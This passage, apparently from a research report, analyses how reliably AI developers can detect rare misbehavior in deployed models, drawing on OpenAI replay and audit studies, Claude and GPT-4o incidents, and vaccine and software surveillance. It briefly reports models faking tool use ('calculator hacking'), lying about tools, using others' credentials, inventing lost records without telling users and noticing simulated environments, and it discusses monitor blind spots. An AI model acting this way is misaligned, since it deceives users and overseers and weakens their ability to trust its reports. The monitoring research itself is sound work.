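This requires an expected count of 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The expected count is this high mostly because the audit requires ten instances. If one instance were enough to recognize a new behavior, the expected count would only need to be 5.3.

The audit of production conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. Under the study's assumptions, this rules out any new kind that occurs in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 responses. A behavior slightly rarer than that could still occur 2,800 times a day at the large service in the earlier examples.

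By the same rule, ruling out a new behavior that occurs once per million conversations requires 20 million conversations, 29 times the study's largest sample. The large service logs that many interactions in about five hours, the middle service in 20 days, and the small service in five and a half years. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, the chance that a one-in-a-million behavior appears ten times is about four in a billion.

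The calculation also assumes perfect recall. If the audit recognized only half the instances and still needed ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's recall comes from one behavior, calculator hacking. The researchers applied the audit to replayed GPT-5.1 responses and concluded that it would have found this behavior before release. According to OpenAI, however, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study, so finding it provides little evidence that the audit would notice something that appeared only ten times in 700,000 conversations.

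OpenAI gives a floor of one in 200,000 messages for measuring a behavior's rate with the replay method. This is lower than the audit's threshold because that threshold is for discovering an unknown behavior with 95% confidence. At a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one instance on average, and none 37% of the time.

Detecting a change in a behavior's rate takes more data than finding an instance of the behavior. By the earlier condition for unequal windows, samples of 200,000 before a release and 700,000 after it are enough to detect a doubling with 80% power if the baseline rate is at least 5.8 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate was above that for 17 of the 20 behaviors. At a baseline of one per million, both samples would have to be about 58 times as large.

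### How close the forecasts came

Across the three models, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and OpenAI reports that the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
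| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two. These include the forecast for a behavior not shown in the table, in which the model claims to have had real-world experiences.

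Williams and colleagues also checked how often the replay predicted the direction of a change. They could compare it with Challenging Prompts on nine behaviors over three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of these, the measured rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, because none of the models failed any of those prompts. Across all 20 behaviors, the replay got the direction right in 84% of changes at least this large.

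The 92% figure for changes larger than a factor of 1.5 comes from only 13 cases, so its 95% interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%. For smaller changes, the replay predicted the right direction in 8 of 14 cases, little better than chance. Over all 27 changes, it predicted the right direction 74% of the time. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by more than a factor of 1.5, so it can't expect 92% of its forecasts to have the right direction.

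Most of the replay's advantage over the previous rate also came from behaviors whose rates changed a lot. The replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Because the replay has errors too, it can show a shift in a behavior whose rate has barely changed.

The forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast was for a more than sixfold drop, but the rate roughly tripled. Chance can't explain the difference, because 100,000 responses would contain about 35 instances at the measured rate and about two at the forecast rate. Replaying more conversations would have made the forecast more precise without correcting it.

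To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the mix of conversations were the same as in production, any clear difference between the replay and production rates had to come from the replay setup. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays used a different response-generation system from the one in production, a problem they have since fixed.

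This check requires the new model's own traffic, so a developer can run it only after release. Before release, the developer can replay the old model on its own past conversations and compare the result with its measured rate. This would reveal errors that affect both models, but not errors specific to the new one.

### What the extremism rates can show

The measured rate of extremist content was 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The 18-fold increase after GPT-5 is the largest reported for any behavior that the researchers compared with Challenging Prompts.

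The GPT-5 rate of 0.1 per 100,000 doesn't fit the listed sample size. With about 200,000 conversations and one graded response in each, a single instance would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. A rate that rounds to 0.1 requires at least about 670,000 responses. Williams and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Other figures also suggest a larger sample. The researchers add half an instance to each count before calculating ratios, so that they can include counts of zero. In 200,000 responses, that would add 0.25 per 100,000 to GPT-5.2's rate and make the increase to GPT-5.4 about 4.4-fold, but they report 5.6-fold. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study by two of the same researchers, describes the production samples as "at least on the order of 200,000 conversations per model". The actual numbers may therefore be much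 higher.

The next table gives exact 95% intervals for the extremism rates, per 100,000 responses. The listed samples would imply 0.2 instances for GPT-5 and 1.6 for GPT-5.2, so the calculation uses 0 and 2. The last column assumes instead that each of the three earlier models had a sample of 1 million.

| Model | Reported rate | Instances in the listed sample | Interval, listed sample | Interval, larger sample |
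|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 1.8 | 0.003 to 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.5 to 5.1 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 32 | 3.1 to 6.5 | 3.1 to 6.5 |

If the rates were computed from the listed samples, extremist content rose from no instances for GPT-5 to four for GPT-5.1. If both models had the same underlying rate, all four would fall in the later sample one time in 16, so a test at the 5% level would not detect an increase. With a million responses per model, the counts would be 1 and 20, and the probability of such an uneven split would be about one in 95,000. Without knowing how many responses the rates were computed from, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.1 produced more extremist content than GPT-5.

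The evidence for an increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is stronger. Even with the listed samples, a split this uneven would have only a 1.1% chance of occurring if the rate had not changed. That is significant at the 5% level for one behavior, but not at the 0.25% level that applies when a developer tests 20 behaviors. The data would also be compatible with an increase of only 1.4-fold.

These intervals treat instances as independent. Bursts from a single user matter less here than in a complete log, because a small random sample of ChatGPT's traffic rarely includes two responses from the same burst. A news event that leads many users to ask about an extremist group could still raise the rate for weeks.

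If the reported GPT-5 rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is accurate, the extremism grader wrongly flagged at most about one harmless GPT-5 response per million. For fabricated facts in GPT-5.4, the same reasoning allows up to 322 false flags per 100,000. But the extremism grader may have made more errors on later models' responses. An increase from one false flag per million to 20 would by itself produce the reported increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

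### Variation from week to week

The rate of the typical behavior varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones, but the pattern reversed for the quarter of behaviors with the largest variation. Williams and colleagues based this on weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. They excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered only two weeks.

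Changes in the traffic are one reason behavior rates differ between releases. The researchers had GPT-5.4 respond to replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic and from its own. The model and replay setup were the same, but the rates of some behaviors still differed between the two sets, by a factor of about 2.5 at most. OpenAI's system prompt updates and other adjustments during the deployments may also have caused real shifts between releases.

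Chance adds more variation. The listed GPT-5.1 sample covers four weeks, at about 50,000 conversations a week. A behavior with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce five instances a week on average, and the counts for two such weeks would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about 59% of the time. The listed GPT-5 sample averages only about 14,000 conversations a week. Larger samples would reduce this effect, but with the listed sizes it is hard to tell how much of the reported variation is real.

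Suppose ordinary changes in use move a behavior's true rate up or down by about 40%, independently each week. Even with unlimited traffic, comparing one week before a release with one week after would detect a doubling of the rate only about a third of the time. Comparing four weeks on each side would detect it 79% of the time.

Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations would improve forecasts, because those are likely to be closest to what the new model will receive. Older conversations remain useful for detecting slow drift.

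### Coding agents and public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may call tools that the old one never called. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In their Codex study, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, the code as it was then, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services.

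The researchers then asked a GPT-5.4 model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, its misalignment rates were similar to those in the real sessions, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the error bars.

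OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Assuming both models ran every task once, a sample of this size would detect a halving with 80% power only if the lower rate was at least about one in 3,000 tasks.

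Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 public WildChat conversations to forecast production rates for five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for behaviors involving tools and multi-step work, which are scarce in WildChat's mostly short chats. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a behavior that occurs three times per 100,000 responses.

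Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag the responses it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment testing tool, and ranking them by flag rate gave almost the same order as Petri's results. But these rates come from old public prompts, not from each company's own users, and an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. The ranking may also depend mostly on common faults, such as made-up facts, and provide little information about rare ones.

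In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI writes that rare failures may take a long time to detect, and that changes in users, tasks and settings make models harder to compare. Its monitors may miss misbehavior, and when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done without the safeguard. OpenAI recommends comparing models on a fixed set of production conversations, but warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to an agent that its environment is artificial.

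The company has AI agents change tasks and environments to search for failures that are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too harmful to wait for. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and others that replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user. Because the agents look for conditions that cause failures, the number they find doesn't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

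## How past changes in deployed models were noticed

Developers have published accounts of several unintended changes in deployed models. In most of these cases, users noticed the change first, and it affected hundreds or thousands of interactions per million.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to the infrastructure that runs the models, so the deployed system changed even though the weights did not.

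The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the responses worse. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to those servers.

| Service | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, from August 5 | 0.8% | 8,000 |
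| Anthropic's own, worst hour on August 31 | 16% | 160,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 | under 0.0004% | under 4 |

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one misrouted message. This is much larger than the share of requests that were misrouted because each user sends many requests. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got many bad responses while others got none, and their reports contradicted one another.

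The second bug, on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain Thai characters, for example. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which triggered a compiler fault. Until Anthropic removed it, a workaround from December 2024 had masked this fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the failures changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

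Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group, missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, and misrouting lowers that to 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 770,000 questions before the change and another 770,000 after it. If 16% of requests are misrouted, about 1,900 before and 1,900 after are enough. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, since a test that bypasses the faulty router can't detect the fault, however many questions it includes.

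Users began reporting worse responses in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. Suppose 1,000 requests per million lead to a complaint even when routed correctly, and one misrouted request in 50 leads to an additional one. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise complaints by 16%, which could look like ordinary variation. In the worst hour of misrouting, complaints would more than quadruple. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Even when complaints spiked on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect the spike with that day's traffic change.

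Privacy controls slowed the investigation. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely search the logs for the failures they needed to reproduce. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations.

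Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the coding agent:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
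- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, which hurt the quality of its code. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Again, the first reports looked like normal variation, and neither staff use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made the second bug harder to reproduce. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. User reports started the search, but Anthropic identified this cause only through a controlled comparison, in which it removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop.

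### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes.

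OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

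A larger A/B test might not have revealed the update's sycophancy, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update's training had used the same kind of ratings as a reward. The test therefore partly measured how well the training had raised those ratings. OpenAI believes that adding this reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

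After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not report how often the sycophantic responses occurred, but they were common enough for people to notice within days.

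### Searching for unhappy users

In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to find failures that nobody has listed in advance (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, judged whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain it, and grouped the problems by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave.

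A user's reaction can provide information that the response lacks. In one case, ChatGPT answered an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro with one that deleted entire rows. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it and reported losing all their data. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although no one had specified what to look for, so it can reveal changes between versions when they affect enough conversations.

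Doubling the odds of finding a violation doesn't help much when violations are very rare. Suppose sentiment worsens in 5% of conversations, and a violation is twice as likely in those as in the rest. Reading only that 5% would uncover about 10% of the violations. If one in a million of the other conversations contains a violation, the judge would have to read an average of 500,000 conversations with worsening sentiment to find one violation.

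The method also depends on the user reacting. In calculator hacking, for example, a person who receives a plausible answer can't tell that the model only pretended to search for it. Sheahan's judges found some problems that users seemed unaware of, but only in conversations where the user's mood had worsened for other reasons. One was a possible romance scam, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. The search flagged the conversation because the message itself expressed distress, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

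In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and estimate how often users give no sign of a problem. The model labeled 62,557 conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 9% were mixed, and a monitor relying on overt signs would have caught only the remaining 12%. OpenAI's judges also check for subtle changes in tone, so they should catch more.

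The 79% share of failures that were invisible partly reflects how short the conversations are. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object. In longer conversations, the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have complained.

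Users may also like a harmful response. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users rated these interactions more positively than average, and the same was true when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often because those users said they regretted it. A search for unhappy users would therefore tend to find the regretted actions and miss the false beliefs.

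### Changes found in production data

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, or 760 per million. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June.

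The researchers used the same classifier and instructions for every month, which rules out a new grader as the cause. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because rates also increased within those topics. But they couldn't tell whether the model had changed, users had begun to confide more, or different people had begun leaving ratings. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but built up over several months instead of appearing at once.

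OpenAI found a less serious change after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

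This count needed very little data. By the earlier formula, detecting a 175% rise from a known baseline takes an expected count of about 3.6. Even if the word had appeared in only one response per million, ChatGPT would have produced enough responses in about two minutes at its mid-2025 volume. The difficult part was knowing which word to count. A developer could avoid this problem by testing 100,000 words at once, which would require an expected count of about 20 for each word with a Bonferroni correction. But this test would also flag words that became more common because of the news or a new game.

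OpenAI didn't find the cause until after it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when the creatures became even more frequent. This time it broke the counts down by ChatGPT's personality settings. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to contain the word as any other. OpenAI traced this to a training reward that favored metaphors with creatures. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. By then OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

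### How the cases compare

| Change | How common | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | 0.8%, later up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | User reports | About three weeks to an investigation, 30 days to a fix |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | The new default, which most users kept | User reports | 34 days to reversal |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | User reports | 15 days to a fix |
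| Sycophantic GPT-4o | No rate published, but noticeable within days | User feedback and internal signals | Two to three days |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Up 175%, mostly in 2.5% of responses | User complaints, then a word count | Same month for the increase, about four months for the cause |
| Riskier conversations with Claude | Under 10% of rated interactions | A later search of old data | About seven months from the sharp rise to publication |

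In most of these cases, the developer spent the delay working out what to count or which of several recent changes was responsible. These delays therefore aren't comparable with the detection delay of a CUSUM, which assumes that someone is already counting the behavior.

Only the misrouting on Vertex AI was nearly as rare as one in a million requests. A customer who sent 10,000 requests there had at most a 4% chance of having one or more misrouted. The same bug was at least 2,000 times as common on Anthropic's own service, where enough users complained to prompt an investigation. If it had occurred only on Vertex AI, complaints would probably never have exposed it.

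### Changes that nobody noticed

The known cases are a biased sample because they include only changes that someone noticed. Suppose developers accidentally make 100 changes, 50 that affect 1% of interactions and 50 that affect one in a million. If they notice 80% of the first group and 2% of the second, the record will contain 40 changes from the first group and one from the second. A reader might wrongly conclude that changes affecting so few interactions hardly ever happen.

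The recorded delays are biased in the same way. A list of known changes compiled in autumn 2026 can't include one from January of that year that will take a year to find. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it usually shares less technical detail than it did about the three bugs of 2025.

Some changes are noticed without a complaint. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes with hourly tests, and 34 of these affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details.

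Even a dedicated investigation can miss a fault. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints that the coding agent had gotten worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found several smaller problems and shifts in behavior, but no single large cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch disputes how complete that search was, saying that a fault in the Codex program, released on October 1, was still there when he reported it on January 8, 2026, 99 days later.

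A developer can estimate how many changes it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose user reports reveal ten changes and automated tests reveal eight, with four on both lists. The tests found 40% of the changes that users reported. If the tests also found 40% of all changes, there were 20 in total, of which six remain unknown. But users and automated tests both tend to find changes in common behaviors, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low. If neither method can detect a change in a one-in-a-million behavior, the estimate leaves out such changes.

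## What vaccine, software and vehicle records show

Other fields have assessed rare failures for much longer than AI developers have. Vaccine researchers look for side effects that occur in one in 10,000 infants. Aviation authorities require that some systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, and the United States has about one road death for every 92 million miles driven.

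### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, an infant vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. This difference was not statistically significant. Even if the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group 39% of the time. The manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and government advisers recommended watching for it.

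CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 cases of intussusception reported by July 7, 1999 to VAERS, the US national system for suspected vaccine side effects. Infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses by June 1. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted 51 of every 100,000 infants with intussusception each year. At that rate, 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Twelve of the reported cases occurred in that week, so a simple comparison showed no increase.

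The comparison was misleading because many cases never reach VAERS, and this underreporting hid the whole increase. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* cites a later estimate of one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. The full course was three doses, so 1.5 million doses went to at least 500,000 infants and, at that rate, would have caused at least 50 extra cases. Adding the roughly 15 cases expected by chance gives at least 65, and VAERS had received reports of fewer than a quarter of them.

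The timing of the reported cases was more revealing. Twelve of the 15 began within a week of a dose, and the other three were spread over the next seven weeks. But doctors may be more likely to report an illness that follows a vaccination closely, so CDC also used hospital records from two places:

| Population | Doses given | Cases within a week of a dose | Expected at the background rate |
|---|---|---|---|
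| Kaiser Permanente, Northern California | 16,627 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Minnesota | About 53,500 | 3 | 0.52 |

CDC considered both studies too small to establish a significant difference. Together they contain four cases, when about 0.7 would be expected. A count that high would occur by chance about one time in 200. This calculation applies the New York rate to Minnesota and ignores the infants' ages, which also affect the risk.

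CDC described the evidence as inconclusive but was concerned because the findings from all three sources were consistent. On July 16, it recommended suspending the vaccine, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. A pause would do relatively little harm, because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away and more data would arrive before then. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield later that year.

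### Why vaccination dates help

Suppose a vaccine causes one extra case per 10,000 infants, always in the week after the first dose. Over a full year, the rate among vaccinated infants rises from 51 to 61 per 100,000. Detecting that rise from a known baseline with 80% power takes about 350,000 infants. In the week after the dose alone, the rate rises from about 1 to 11 per 100,000, so about 29,000 infants are enough.

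An AI developer knows when it released a model, but the model can show a new behavior at any time afterwards, so there is no short risk period to isolate. Gradual drift, or a change in one agent's memory, doesn't even have a known starting date. If the log identifies opportunities for the behavior, looking only at those has an effect similar to isolating a risk period.

Vaccine researchers can also compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated children from the same months. A developer can similarly compare users of the old and new models during a staged release, but not if it moves everyone to the new model at once.

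The hospitals in these studies treated sick infants whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine, and imaging confirmed all 15 cases reported to VAERS. A diagnosis of intussusception meant much the same in 1999 as in 1991, and every infant received the same licensed product. Deployment logs often contain no separate record of harm, so the count depends on a grader reading the response. Both the grader and the model may change between periods.

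### A sequential test for vaccine safety

Researchers have monitored new vaccines in near real time since 2005. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes one of the first projects, which combined weekly data from eight US health plans to check a meningococcal vaccine. The project used the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety* cites a 2011 paper by Kulldorff and colleagues for this test.

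Let c be the number of cases so far and μ the number expected without any added risk. If the vaccine multiplies the rate by R, the likelihood ratio is

R^c · e^(−(R − 1)μ).

The test uses the value of R that fits the data best, which is c/μ. The logarithm of the ratio is then

c · ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and the score is zero otherwise. Before starting, the researchers choose the expected count at which surveillance will end. They set the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm up to that point is 5%. If surveillance ends at 20 expected cases, the threshold is about 3.63.

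For RotaShield, 20 expected cases in the week after a dose would correspond to about 2 million doses. The four cases in California and Minnesota give a score of 3.8, and three would have given 2.2. A system that had followed both populations from the start would therefore have raised an alarm at the fourth case, after no more than about 70,000 doses.

The same test would also raise an alarm if a single case appeared within the first 1,000 doses. In *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva studied a rule that requires several cases before any alarm. At the same false-alarm rate, such a rule can increase power and shorten the average time to an alarm, because it reserves the permitted probability of a false alarm for decisions based on more cases.

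If an AI behavior's rate doubles from one to two per million at release and instances arrive at exactly the average rate, the score reaches 3.63 after about 9.4 million interactions. Like other tests that start at release, this test is slow to detect later changes. A CUSUM is better for those.

Detecting a shift also requires an accurate expected count. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near-real-time vaccine surveillance systems and found that only 75% of the studies dealt with confounding, usually by adjusting the expected rate. Delays in the health data were another problem. AI logs arrive faster, but a developer must still adjust for changes in who uses the model and for what.

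The rotavirus vaccines that replaced RotaShield show how a small risk can remain after several reassuring results. Large trials ruled out a risk of intussusception as high as RotaShield's, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. For one of the newer vaccines, RotaTeq, *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports 160 cases in VAERS by September 2007, which showed no overall increase but clustered in the first week after a dose. Analyses of health-plan data up to February 2010 also found no increase.

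Later studies in several countries found a risk of one to two extra cases per 100,000 infants. The background rate in the week after a dose is about one per 100,000, so one extra case per 100,000 doubles the rate, and detecting that increase takes about 900,000 doses. The trials had correctly ruled out a risk of one extra case in 10,000, but not a risk a tenth as large.

### Software that would take a million years to test

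Engineers who write aircraft software want to know before the first flight that it almost never fails. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. One copy of the software would have to run continuously for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

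Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't solve the problem. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight system that processes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10^15 per input. If the program's trend continued, reaching that level would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

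Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, the probability that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure therefore has a one-half chance of running another t₀ hours without failure, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds that the system will survive a million, essentially has to believe it has those odds before the test begins.

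These numbers are less discouraging for AI, because a rate of one per million is about 360 million times the rate required per input in the flight example, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli note that an average of 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month meets the same one-in-a-billion requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second.

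Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that fast computers make very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence then depends on whether the test setup and the test oracle (whatever decides that an output is right) are trustworthy. For an AI log, the oracle is the grader, whose false positives can far outnumber the instances of a rare behavior.

The software also has to stay the same. A bug fix can introduce a worse bug, so Littlewood and Strigini say engineers need a long run without failures after each fix to regain their earlier confidence. Retraining a model raises the same problem and usually changes far more than a bug fix does.

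### Evidence from the design

Engineers can also draw on what they know about how a system was made. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of such evidence in 1993 and found all of them too weak to support ultra-low failure rates:

- A company's record supports only modest claims. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance of failure.
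- A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its environment, and the real environment may differ from it.
- Running two separately written versions helps less than it seems to, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
- Making small changes to a trusted design helps only if the effects of each change are simple and well understood.

Combining the evidence gives more confidence, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement. Looking back in 2011, they put more emphasis on the chance that a program has no relevant fault. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that it has none, the program has at most a 1% chance of ever failing from such a fault, however long it runs. Testing alone could not support such a strong claim.

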